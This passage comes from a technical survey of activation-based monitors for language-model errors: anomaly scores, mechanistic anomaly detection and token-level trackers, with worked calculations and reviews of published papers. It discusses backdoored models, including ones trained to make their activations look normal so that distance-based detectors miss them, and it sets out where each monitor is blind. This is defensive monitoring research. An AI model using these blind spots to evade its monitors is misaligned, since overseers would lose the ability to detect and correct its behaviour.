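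Suppose reviewers have removed the false alarms, leaving 60 true errors found by detector A and 40 found by detector B, with 20 in common. B found 20 of A's 60 errors, or a third. If B finds a third of all errors, its 40 finds imply a total of

N = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

The two detectors together found 60 + 40 − 20 = 80 different errors, so an estimated 40 remain undetected. Their combined recall would be about 67%. With counts this small, the estimated total of 120 errors has a standard error of about 15, even if the method's assumptions hold.

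The method's main assumption is that every item has the same chance of capture, as *Mark-Evaluate* (2020) states in applying it to generated text. Novel errors are likely to violate this assumption. Suppose there are another 100 errors of a type that neither detector can find. The counts of 60, 40 and 20 stay the same, so the estimate is still 120, but the true total is 220 and combined recall is 36%.

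The same bias appears in a milder form whenever the errors that are hard for A are also hard for B. Let a and b be the probabilities that A and B catch a particular error. On average across errors, the expected overlap is

N × (mean of a × mean of b + covariance of a and b)

The estimate assumes zero covariance. A positive covariance makes the overlap larger than it would be under independence, so the estimated total is too low. Two probes trained on the same labels probably have this problem, because they are likely to miss the same errors. Detectors that specialise in different errors make the estimate too high. If A and B had only five errors in common, the estimate would be 480.

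Replacing detector B with a random audit removes the bias, provided the reviewers recognise the errors. An audit gives every error the same chance of capture, including errors that no detector can find, so the covariance is zero. But the audit needs to be large. Checking 10,000 of the 100,000 responses in the earlier example would reveal about ten errors, of which the detector might have flagged six. The estimated recall would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 26% to 88%, and a novel type that made up a tenth of the errors would appear about once.

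## Anomaly scores learned from normal activations

An anomaly detector learns only from normal activations and scores a new activation by how far it lies from them, so its builders do not have to foresee any type of error. However, it can only detect errors that make the activations unusual, and it raises false alarms whenever something harmless makes them unusual.

### One-class detection

To build such a detector, an operator collects a reference set of activations from normal cases, fits a model to it, and chooses a formula to score new activations by their distance from that model. The operator then sets the threshold on other normal cases, as for a probe. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) calls this setting semi-supervised because the training data must contain no anomalies. Older papers call it one-class classification.

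The threshold has to be set on normal cases that weren't used to fit the model, because the model fits its own reference set too closely. Suppose an operator estimates a mean and a covariance from 200 Gaussian activations with 100 coordinates. The average squared Mahalanobis distance (described below) from the estimated mean is about 100 for those 200 activations and about 204 for new activations from the same source. A threshold that 5% of the reference set exceeds would therefore flag almost every new normal case.

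### Distance from a mean

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation h lies from the reference mean m, relative to how much normal activations vary in that direction:

D² = (h − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m)

Here Σ is the covariance of the reference set. Suppose two coordinates have mean zero, unit variance and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because normal activations rarely have one coordinate high and the other low.

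The formula works poorly when the reference set has several clusters. If half the normal activations lie around −5 on some coordinate and half around +5, the mean is 0. An activation at 0 then gets the lowest possible score, although no normal activation is near it. Azizian and colleagues found that activations cluster by task, so a reference set covering several tasks may well have such gaps.

A second difficulty is that 200 examples can vary in at most 199 directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is zero along the other 3,897, so Σ has no inverse. An operator can add a small constant to every variance, which means guessing how much normal activations vary in the directions the sample does not cover. The operator can instead ignore those directions, but will then miss any error that moves the activations only along them.

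A Gaussian mixture handles clusters by giving each its own mean, covariance and share πₖ of the reference set. The score is the negative logarithm of the combined density:

score = −log Σₖ πₖ N(h; mₖ, Σₖ)

In the example with two clusters (and unit variance within each), an activation at 0 scores 11.8 higher than one at the centre of either cluster. But a mixture requires estimating more covariances from the same data and choosing the number of clusters. A cluster can also shrink onto a few nearly identical examples, which makes the density there extremely high but does little to help the detector score other activations.

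### Neighbours and boundaries

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the reference set is around a new activation with how crowded it is around that activation's neighbours. For each of the k nearest reference examples o, the method calculates

reach(h, o) = max(distance from o to its own k-th neighbour, distance from h to o)

The local density at h is 1 divided by the average reach, and

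LOF(h) = average local density of the k neighbours / local density at h

An LOF near 1 is normal. If a new activation has an average reach of 3 and each of its neighbours has an average reach of 1, its LOF is 3. The method handles clusters of different density, but it requires storing the reference set, and its results depend on k. Near-duplicates in the reference set cause false alarms, because a harmless variation on a tightly packed group of examples gets a very high score.

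A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the reference set. With the usual Gaussian kernel, its score is

score = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ |h − xᵢ|²)

where the xᵢ are reference examples. Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the offset ρ so that at most a chosen share of the reference set lies outside the boundary, where the score is positive. The width setting γ is the weak point. If γ is too large, each reference example becomes a small island and every new case counts as abnormal. If it is too small, the boundary also encloses the gaps between clusters. An operator without examples of errors has little to go on in choosing it.

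### The cost of dimension

In the earlier example with three coordinates, neither probe did better than random alarms on errors that shifted only the third coordinate by 2 noise units. At a 5% FPR, the squared distance from the mean catches about 36% of errors that move the activations by that amount in any direction. A probe trained on the right direction catches 64%.

This gap widens with the number of coordinates, because the squared distance includes the noise in all of them. With unit noise in d coordinates, a normal activation has an average squared distance of d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). A shift of 2 adds only 4 on average for any d, while the standard deviation is about 91 with 4,096 coordinates.

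The table compares the squared distance with a probe whose weight vector is at a typical random angle to the shift (cosine 1/√d). All figures assume a 5% FPR.

| Coordinates | Squared distance: recall on a shift of 2 | Squared distance: shift needed for 50% recall | Randomly aligned probe: shift needed for 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 16% | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 9% | 5.0 | 16.4 |
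| 4,096 | 5.5% | 12.3 | 105 |

A probe trained on the right direction needs a shift of only 1.6 for 50% recall, regardless of the number of dimensions, so it detects small errors of a known type far better than a distance score does. But if an error moves the activations in an unforeseen direction, a distance score in 4,096 dimensions can detect a shift about one-ninth as long as the shift a randomly aligned probe needs.

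LOF and the one-class SVM have a similar problem because both depend on distances between pairs of activations. In 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between two normal activations averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. Shifting one of them by 2 raises that average by only 4.

Operators can reduce the noise by keeping only some directions, usually the principal components, along which the reference set varies most. If an operator keeps 20 of 4,096 directions, recall for a shift of 2 rises from 5.5% to 16% when the shift lies entirely within those 20 and falls to 5% when it lies entirely outside them.

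### A single angle

LatentBiopsy takes this reduction to its limit by keeping one direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, built it to detect harmful prompts from examples of safe ones. The method finds the leading principal component c of the activations on 200 ordinary instructions, then measures the angle between a new prompt's activation and c:

θ = arccos(h·c / |h|)

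It fits a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ to the angles of the safe prompts. Apart from a constant, the anomaly score is (θ − μ)² / (2σ²). An anomaly is therefore a prompt whose activation makes an unusually large or small angle with c.

Llorente-Saguer tested the method on six versions of two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. It distinguished 520 harmful requests from 520 ordinary instructions with an AUROC between 0.937 and 0.964. At the threshold that catches 90% of the harmful requests, precision was between 0.875 and 0.928, so the detector would flag 7% to 13% of ordinary instructions. It perfectly separated harmful requests from 250 harmless prompts with aggressive wording.

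Harmful requests had larger angles than ordinary instructions in one model family and smaller angles in the other, so the method had to count both large and small angles as anomalies to work on both families. Detection worked about as well on versions of the models that could no longer refuse requests because the direction that controls refusal had been removed from their weights.

Using two to four principal components instead of one lowered the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.063, which is consistent with detection getting harder as dimensions are added. But a detector with one direction has much the same blind spot as a linear probe. If an error moves the activation at right angles to c, the direction in which safe prompts differ most from each other, the angle between the activation and c changes only because the activation's length changes. The method does not ensure that c is a good direction for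 finding anomalies.

Harmful requests may also be less distinctive than these results suggest. Their angles had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05 radians, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for ordinary instructions. Llorente-Saguer suspects that the harmful prompts, which all come from AdvBench, share a template that produces nearly identical activations. If so, the detector might be responding to their wording rather than their harmfulness. Llorente-Saguer also used the harmful prompts to choose the layer, although the AUROC was above 0.88 at every layer.

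### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder learns which combinations of coordinates normal activations have. Its encoder compresses an activation into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder tries to restore the original. Training on the reference set makes the restored activation ĥ close to h for normal cases. The anomaly score is the average squared difference over the n coordinates:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ (hⱼ − ĥⱼ)²

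Wagner (2025), in *Unmasking Hidden Defects in AI with Anomaly Detection in LLM Representation Space*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, used this score to detect hallucinations. Wagner trained an autoencoder only on activations from truthful answers and treated activations it reconstructed poorly as anomalies. Hallucinations produced anomalies at particular tokens, especially in the middle and later layers. An autoencoder that read single tokens did better than detectors that read whole sequences.

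According to Wagner, the method transferred well across tasks and models. It was most reliable on severe factual errors and weaker on minor or incomplete ones, which the dimension example would predict if minor errors move the activations less. The method also needs someone to check which answers are truthful, but it doesn't require collecting wrong answers of every kind.

The assumption behind reconstruction error is that a network trained on normal cases will reconstruct anomalies badly. Bouman and Heskes prove that this can fail even for activations very far from the reference set. Their simplest case is principal component analysis (PCA), which reconstructs a centred activation as VVᵀh, where the columns of V are the principal components it keeps. Any point a = Vc, for any list of numbers c, lies in the space that these components span. Since the columns of V are perpendicular and have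 length 1, VᵀV is the identity matrix, and

VVᵀa = VVᵀVc = Vc = a

The reconstruction is perfect and the score is zero, however large the numbers in c are. An error that moves the activations ten times further than usual along a normal direction can therefore score lower than an ordinary case. Bouman and Heskes show the same for linear autoencoders and find similar failures in nonlinear ones. The Mahalanobis distance would flag such a point, because it also measures distance along the normal directions.

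A detector can also miss an anomaly that lies between groups of normal cases. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) call this failure "join blindness" in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*. Suppose some normal activations lie along the first axis of a three-dimensional space and the rest along the second. A linear autoencoder that reconstructs both groups perfectly must leave (5, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) unchanged. Because it is linear, it must also leave their sum, (5, 5, 0), unchanged. The reconstruction error at that point is therefore zero, even though the nearest normal activation is 5 units away.

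A nonlinear autoencoder could in principle learn to reconstruct points on the two axes but not the rest of the plane. But ordinary training only rewards it for reconstructing normal cases and doesn't penalize it for reconstructing others. In one experiment, Yamaç and colleagues treated the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal. The autoencoder reconstructed an 8 badly, as it should, but a 1 well, although it had never seen a 1.

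Making the autoencoder smaller can cause the opposite failure. With too little capacity, it may keep only what all groups of normal cases have in common, reconstruct their distinctive parts badly, and raise false alarms. In tests on photographs, one type of autoencoder lost so much fine detail that its squared error on strongly blurred images was about a ninth of its error on sharp ones. Its AUROC for detecting blur was only 0.133.

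Yamaç and colleagues propose training on slightly damaged copies of normal cases. Let s be a normal case, s̃ its damaged copy, ŝ the reconstruction of the damaged copy and δ the distance between s and s̃. The extra training loss is

distance(ŝ, s) + max(0, αδ − distance(ŝ, s̃))

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the undamaged original, and the second pushes it away from the damaged copy, with α setting how far. Across 16 tests with degraded images, this raised the average AUROC from 0.504 to 0.929. It also worked for rain and underwater distortion, neither of which was used in training. However, Yamaç and colleagues prove their guarantee only near the damaged copies, and they tested images, tables and heart recordings, not language models.

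Some language-model errors may have the structure that causes join blindness. For example, a model that gives the capital of the wrong country may be combining a familiar question with a familiar city, both of which appear in many normal activations. Whether autoencoders reconstruct such combinations well is an open question. If they do, that could explain any tendency to detect wild fabrications better than plausible mix-ups.

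### Unusual reasons for a normal output

All of these scores measure how unusual an activation is. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed asking instead whether the model produced its output for the normal reason. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. Normally it predicts an image of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the model may predict the same image for a different reason. The proposal is to find an explanation of the model's predictions on trusted cases, then check whether it also covers a new case.

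An anomaly in this sense is an input that the model handles in an unusual way, whether or not the input itself is unusual. One test case that Christiano suggests is a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model may have written the wrong answer because it could not produce the right one, or because it predicted that the character would not know it.

The proposal depends on a formal definition of an explanation, which ARC did not yet have. Most experiments have therefore used statistical distance as a substitute, on the assumption that a model's activations will be unusual when it produces an output for a different reason than normal.

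### Alice and Bob

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this assumption on models with two ways of answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a character thinks a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The models should answer as accurately as they can when the prompt names Alice and follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it names Bob. Any answer a model reaches by Bob's rule counts as an anomaly, even if it is correct.

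In earlier experiments by the same research group, EleutherAI, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could score well there just by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's. Their reference set contains only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains hard questions with the 12 other names of each kind, so its normal cases also differ from the reference set.

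They tested an online setting, where the detector learns from the reference set alone and has to score each new case as it arrives, and an offline setting, where it can also use the whole unlabelled test set. The offline setting suits an operator who can review a batch of past cases.

Besides activations, they used attribution features, which estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the answer. For each attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, the method estimates how the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head's output were replaced with its average. Using the gradient of that preference avoids a separate run for every head:

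effect ≈ (average output − actual output) · gradient

The table gives the AUROC of LOF in the online setting, with scores combined across layers.

| Task | Llama: activations | Llama: attribution | Mistral: activations | Mistral: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.981 |
| City populations | 0.581 | 0.479 | 0.987 | 0.909 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.583 | 0.537 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
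| Natural-language inference | 0.558 | 0.553 | 0.513 | 0.957 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.659 | 0.658 | 0.432 |
| Science questions | 0.572 | 0.410 | 0.619 | 0.642 |

Some of the low scores are not evidence against the detectors. Llama did not learn to answer differently for Bob on the test questions about hemispheres, natural-language inference (whether one sentence follows from another) and science, so there was little for a detector to find. On the science questions, more than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, so the normal cases also differed drastically between the two sets.

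Other low scores are real misses, because the model had learned Bob's behaviour. Llama learned it on populations and sentiment, yet activation-based LOF was close to chance on both. Mistral learned it on natural-language inference, where LOF scored 0.513 on activations and 0.957 on attribution features. Alice and Bob therefore differed in how the heads affected the answer, even though the activations as a whole did not look unusual. Attribution features did worse than chance on sentiment, so using them for every task would not solve the problem. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

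The detectors generally did well only when Alice and Bob prompts produced clearly different activations. No detector did well when the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations was less than 1% of the activations' total variance. In the dimension example, a shift of length 2 in 4,096 dimensions gives a squared distance of about 0.1% of the total variance.

These AUROCs also do not measure how well the detectors find wrong answers. On Mistral, activation-based LOF flagged Bob's way of answering about as well when the answer was right as when it was wrong. Its AUROC averaged 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.807 on those where they differ.

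### What a batch of cases adds

The best results came from the offline setting, where the "quantum entropy" score reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. It reached 0.975 on Mistral's sentiment questions. The best online averages were 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama.

The score first rescales the test activations so that normal cases vary equally in every direction. It then looks for the direction in which the test set varies most and gives distance along that direction extra weight. If a share p of the test cases have the same shift, of length s, the variance along it is

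1 + p(1 − p)s²

compared with 1 in other directions. The method can therefore recover the direction of an error without any labels, which removes much of the cost of dimension. But it needs many errors of the same type. With a shift of 2, the variance is 2 if half the cases are errors and only 1.04 if 1% are. Bob's answers were common in these tests, so they say little about a rare error. The method also cannot help the first time an error occurs.

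### Changes that did not help

EleutherAI's research update on the Mistral experiments describes several attempts to improve the online detectors. The best detector was the Mahalanobis distance on activations, with an average AUROC of 0.871. Restricting it to the top principal components raised its AUROC on natural-language inference from 0.568 to 0.673, but lowered it on hemispheres from 0.988 to 0.754 and reduced the average to 0.796. An operator without labels could not have known whether the restriction would help or hurt on a given task.

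Combining activations with attribution features did not help on average, whether the researchers joined the features into one list (0.850) or averaged the two scores (0.843). On natural-language inference, the joined list scored 0.468 when they combined the layers, while attribution features alone scored 0.908. Measuring how much the model's answer changed when they reworded the question did no better than chance on average (0.506). A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements scored 0.642.

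Combining several activation-based detectors may not add much. Across tasks and layers, Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of LOF and 0.99 with those of a score based on SAE features, but only 0.60 with those of attribution-based LOF. The high correlations suggest that changing the formula will rarely help on a task where activation distances fail. They do not prove that the methods are interchangeable, because detectors with similar AUROCs can still flag different cases.

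Choosing a layer is another problem, because the best layer varies and finding it usually takes labelled anomalies. Johnston and colleagues avoided the choice by combining all layers. *DUP* (2025) is about removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch a language model to behaviour chosen by an attacker. It combines Mahalanobis distances from only selected layers, because some layers add mostly noise.

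### Testing whether normal cases explain an output

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) return to Christiano's question without using activation distances. Their method makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new case, using the model's original output as the label for the new case. If the new output depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted ones, a change that raises the loss on one should tend to raise it on the others. The score is the average correlation between the new case's loss and the trusted examples' losses, and a low score marks an anomaly.

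Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 for several types of backdoor in language models. These include backdoors in models that an attacker had trained to keep their activations looking normal, which defeats distance-based detectors. The method requires many versions of the weights, so it takes much more computation than one distance calculation.

The theory behind the method fits backdoors better than ordinary mistakes. An attacker wants a backdoor to leave normal performance intact, so it has to depend on weight changes that hardly affect normal cases. The loss on backdoored cases then varies separately from the loss on normal ones. Ordinary mistakes aren't constrained this way. If a model gets a sum wrong using the same weights it uses for correct sums, the losses on the wrong and correct sums may rise and fall together, and the wrong answer would look normal.

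## Tracking an error state across tokens and steps

Most of the detectors described so far judge one activation, or an average of many. A state tracker carries a running estimate from one token or reasoning step to the next and updates it as each activation arrives:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, h_t)

Here h_t is the activation at step t, s_{t−1} is the estimate after the previous step, and f is the update rule. Flagging a run by its highest token score, as the AgentDecept probes did, is a simple form of tracking, with s_t = max(s_{t−1}, score of h_t). This keeps only the highest score so far, while other trackers keep more information between steps.

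| Tracker | What it carries forward | Needs error labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-state Bayesian filter | The probability that the model is in an error state | Yes |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | A running total of unusually high scores | Only if the scores come from a trained probe |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) trained to flag errors | A learned vector | Yes |
| Next-activation predictor | Recent activations or a learned vector | No |

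### Why one activation may not be enough

An error can appear at a token the detector does not read. *HD-NDEs* (2025) compares two answers to the same question that differ in the middle and end in the same words. Their activations, reduced to one dimension, separate where the words differ and nearly coincide again at the last few tokens. The difference may persist in another direction, but a probe on the last token has less signal to detect.

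*Latent Undertow* uses typos to measure how quickly such a trace can fade. Replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the activation at that token by 43° to 56° on average in three models. About ten tokens later, the change was less than 15% of its original size. Errors that affect later text should leave a longer-lasting trace than typos. Goel and colleagues, for instance, could detect their planted numbers from the last token.

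An error can also build up slowly. In the earlier example with three coordinates, a novel error type raised the probe's score by 0.2 noise units, and the probe caught only 7% of cases at a 5% FPR. If the same shift lasted for 100 tokens with independent noise, averaging the scores would divide the noise by ten and raise recall to 64%. But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their noise is probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of tokens, recall would be only 15%. If the error didn't change the score at all, recall would stay at 5% no matter how many tokens the detector averaged.

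### A two-state filter

A two-state Bayesian filter assumes that the model is either working normally or in an error state. Suppose that at each step a normal model has a 2% chance of entering the error state, and that it never leaves. If p_{t−1} is the probability of the error state after the previous step, then before the filter reads the next activation the probability is

q_t = p_{t−1} + 0.02 × (1 − p_{t−1})

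Now suppose the new activation is L_t times likelier in the error state than in the normal state. By Bayes' rule, the updated probability is

p_t = L_t q_t / (L_t q_t + 1 − q_t)

The table starts from a probability of zero and compares evidence that is three times as likely under error (L = 3) with evidence that is equally likely in both states (L = 1).

| Step | L = 3 at every step | L = 1 at every step |
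|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

A detector that used only the fourth activation would put the probability at 0.20 instead of 0.72. The filter's estimate is higher because it also uses the three earlier activations, none of which was strong evidence alone. Tracking can only accumulate a signal that is already there. The last column has none, so its probability rises only because the model has had more chances to go wrong.

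With a novel error, the filter can do even worse than the last column suggests. It has to calculate L from something, usually a probe's scores on labelled errors. If those errors raise the score by δ noise units and the noise is Gaussian, a score of x gives

log L = δ(x − δ/2)

Only scores above δ/2 count as evidence of an error. In the three-coordinate example, known errors raise the score by 2, but the novel type raises it by only 0.2. Each step of the novel error therefore changes log L by 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6 on average. A long run of these errors counts as evidence that nothing is wrong, although a plain average over the same tokens might have caught them.

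### Cumulative sums

The CUSUM test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, does not need a full model of the error. Given a score x_t at each step, it calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold. The slack k is the amount by which a score must exceed normal before it counts. For example, with k = 0.5, the scores 0.2, −0.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.4 give totals of 0, 0, 0.7, 1.1 and 2.0, so a threshold of 2 raises an alarm at the fifth token. A single score of 2 would have raised the total only to 1.5. Because the total cannot fall below zero, a long stretch of normal text does not build up credit that a later error would have to use up.

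The last time the total was zero is also an estimate of when the error began, which here is the third token. This may work less well on real reasoning, where the probes of Subhnil and colleagues had trouble locating the fatal step.

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem, in which scores change from one distribution to another at an unknown time and a monitor has to detect the change quickly while limiting false alarms. A smaller slack makes CUSUM sensitive to weaker errors, but its running total also grows more easily on normal text, so the alarm threshold has to be higher.

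CUSUM on a probe's scores misses the kinds of error that the probe can't detect. Applying it to an anomaly score instead requires no error labels, provided the operator sets the threshold on clean runs. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies CUSUM to the model's uncertainty about each token and treats a sustained rise as a sign of an attack. It still needs labelled attacks, because it chooses the threshold that gives the best F1 score.

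For anomaly scores, it also matters whether the tracker averages before or after measuring distance. In the earlier calculation for 4,096 coordinates, a shift of 2 noise units was almost undetectable at a single token. If the shift stays the same at every token and the noise is independent across tokens, a tracker that averages the squared distances needs about 1,400 tokens to catch half of these errors at a 5% FPR. A tracker that averages the activations first and then measures the distance needs about 38, because averaging reduces the noise in every coordinate. If the shift keeps changing direction, however, it cancels out in the averaged activations, and averaging the squared distances works better.

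### Learned updates

A GRU is a small neural network that learns its update rule from data. Its state is a vector, and ⊙ means multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate:

z_t = sigmoid(W_z h_t + U_z s_{t−1})

r_t = sigmoid(W_r h_t + U_r s_{t−1})

c_t = tanh(W_c h_t + U_c (r_t ⊙ s_{t−1}))

s_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ s_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ c_t

The vector c_t is a proposed new state, and r_t sets how much of the old state goes into it. Each coordinate of z_t sets how far the GRU moves the matching coordinate of the state from its old value (z_t near 0) toward the proposed one (z_t near 1). A linear probe on s_t then gives the error score.

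The GRU can learn which events matter and how long to remember them, but training on labelled errors fits both to the known error types. It also has more capacity than a linear probe to learn shortcuts. With a state of 64 numbers and activations of 4,096 numbers, it has about 800,000 weights, while the probe has about 4,100.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) treats the start of a hallucination as the change to detect, and interprets a token-labelling recurrent network as a CUSUM test with a learned log L. This interpretation relies on training the network with a cross-entropy loss, so it requires labelled hallucinations.

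### Predicting the next activation

A tracker can work without labels by predicting the next activation and using the prediction error as an anomaly score. Unlike reconstruction error, which measures whether an activation is normal on its own, this score measures whether it is normal given the ones before it.

Barenholtz (2026), in *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, used a very simple predictor. It fits a straight line through the activations of the last three words and extends the line by one step. For three words, this works out as

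predicted h_t = (4h_{t−1} + h_{t−2} − 2h_{t−3}) / 3

The score is the distance between the predicted and actual activations. In ordinary stories, it was almost uncorrelated with how improbable each word was under the model (r = 0.04), so it could add information to a detector based on output probabilities.

Barenholtz wanted to predict how long people take to read each word, but the experiments also show why the score could cause false alarms. A "garden-path" sentence such as "The horse raced past the barn fell" is correct but hard to parse. The score was much higher at the word that resolves the sentence, here "fell", than in a version with clearer grammar.

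The straight-line rule also has trouble with lasting errors. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is 0 for several words, then jumps to 3 and stays there. The prediction errors from the jump onwards are 3, 1, 2 and 0, so the score is back to normal by the fourth word even though the coordinate is still at 3. If the coordinate instead rises by 0.5 per word, the prediction errors are 0.5 and 0.33, then zero for as long as the rise continues. The rule therefore detects sudden changes but mostly misses slow ones, which are a main reason for using a tracker. A predictor trained on normal text might flag such a large drift as unusual, but it too could adapt once an error has become part of the context.

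*MEND* (2026) takes a related approach to world models, which predict how an environment will change. It trains a network only on real transitions from one state to the next, with no examples of wrong predictions. It then scores each predicted state by how far it would have to move to become a plausible successor. Even correct predictions score as slightly unusual, so *MEND* adjusts the scores using predictions known to be correct.

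The method would be harder to apply to a language model. A world model's prediction can be compared with the environment's actual transitions, but a language model's activations come from its own computation whether its answer is right or wrong. Even with a reference set of checked answers, the activations for a wrong answer could follow the usual transitions.

### Hallucinations in long reasoning

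*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an error in the current step from an error that still affects the reasoning as a whole. Its data are about 200,000 reasoning steps from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answering questions from existing datasets. Claude 4.5 gave each step two labels, one for whether the step introduces something wrong or unsupported and one for whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong.

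The step detector is a probe on a weighted average of the step's token activations, with the last token weighted 2.7 times as much as the first. Its AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.93. This is 0.02 to 0.05 higher than the AUROC of SAPLMA, a classifier by Azaria and Mitchell that is usually applied to the last token.

For the reasoning as a whole, a second probe reads the same average along with the step detector's score. Training pushes its score c_prefix up when it falls below the step score c_step, by adding the penalty

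max(0, c_step − c_prefix)² × c_step²

The penalty is 0.20 for a confident step alarm of 0.9 with an overall score of 0.4, and 0.004 for a weak alarm of 0.3 with an overall score of 0.1.

Lu and colleagues apply the second probe separately at each step and rely on the model's activations to summarise the earlier ones. The probe does not carry its previous score forward, so it is not a state tracker in the sense of the equation above. The table compares it with a probe that weights all tokens so far equally. The "final" columns give the AUROC at the last step for predicting whether the complete answer is wrong.

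| Model | All steps: equal-weight probe | All steps: step-guided probe | Final: equal-weight probe | Final: step-guided probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.611 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.787 | 0.811 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.873 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.922 |

The only large gain is for Llama's final answers. The gains over all steps are at most 0.013, about the size of the reported margins of error. The paper also reports that the method classifies 78% of reasoning traces correctly, which matches its accuracy on Llama's final answers. But about 73% of those answers were wrong, so labeling every answer as wrong would have been nearly as accurate.

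Lu and colleagues observe that the overall score rises quickly after a bad step and falls only after several good ones, and interpret this as a property of hallucination. The penalty may partly cause this pattern, because it can only raise the overall score. They also removed traces whose labels changed in ways they considered illogical, which may have excluded some sudden recoveries.

At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the step detectors found only about a third of the errors in the first third of Llama's traces, but more than 80% in the last third. AUROC fell from about 0.89 to 0.82 over the same stretch, so the detectors had not become better at separating good steps from bad. Errors were more common later in the traces, and the detectors' scores probably rose too, which would explain the higher recall. At this threshold, an operator would get the fewest alarms early in a trace, when stopping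 it would be most useful.

The main comparisons do not include a dataset or an error type that was absent from training, so they say little about unfamiliar errors.

### Errors in the middle of a statement

*HD-NDEs* uses neural differential equations, in which a neural network sets how fast the state changes. In the "controlled" version, the state responds to each change in the activations. Taking one step at a time, the update is roughly

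s_t = s_{t−1} + F(s_{t−1}) (y_t − y_{t−1})

where y is the activation reduced to 1,024 dimensions and F is the network. A linear classifier on the resulting states gives the error score. The "stochastic" version adds random noise to the state's path instead. Both train on labelled true and false statements.

The tests used six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In one group of datasets, GPT-4o had reversed the truth of statements about companies, science, cities and inventions with few changes, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." The new detectors beat the earlier classifiers on these datasets by more than 14 points of AUROC on average. The difference was less than 6 points on four question-answering datasets, where *HD-NDEs* had deliberately paired right and wrong answers with very different wording, which made the last token more informative. This supports the idea that reading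 the whole sequence helps most when the last token carries little information.

To test an unseen topic, *HD-NDEs* trained detectors on three topics and tested them on statements about inventions, using one 13-billion-parameter model.

| Detector | AUROC, trained on inventions | AUROC, trained on the other three topics |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token classifier (SAPLMA) | 0.693 | 0.654 |
| Exact-answer probe (Orgad and colleagues) | 0.702 | 0.694 |
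| Controlled equation | 0.812 | 0.801 |
| Stochastic equation | 0.859 | 0.843 |

The new detectors kept nearly all of their advantage when the topic changed, but the errors were still small edits that reversed a statement's truth. If many of the false statements contained an added "not", a detector that uses every token could learn to look for that word on any topic. The comparison doesn't rule this out because it has no baseline that uses only the words.

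It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from tracking. As written, the equation for the stochastic version has no term for new activations, yet that version often did as well as the controlled one. Access to the whole sequence may matter more than updating an estimate token by token.

### Following layers instead of tokens

A tracker can also follow one token through the model's layers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, measure whether each layer's update to the residual stream points towards the tokens the layer attends to. If it does, they attribute the update mainly to attention, and if not, mainly to the MLP. This gives one number per layer for each token. They average each layer's numbers over all tokens and train a small neural network on the averages, using labelled hallucinations.

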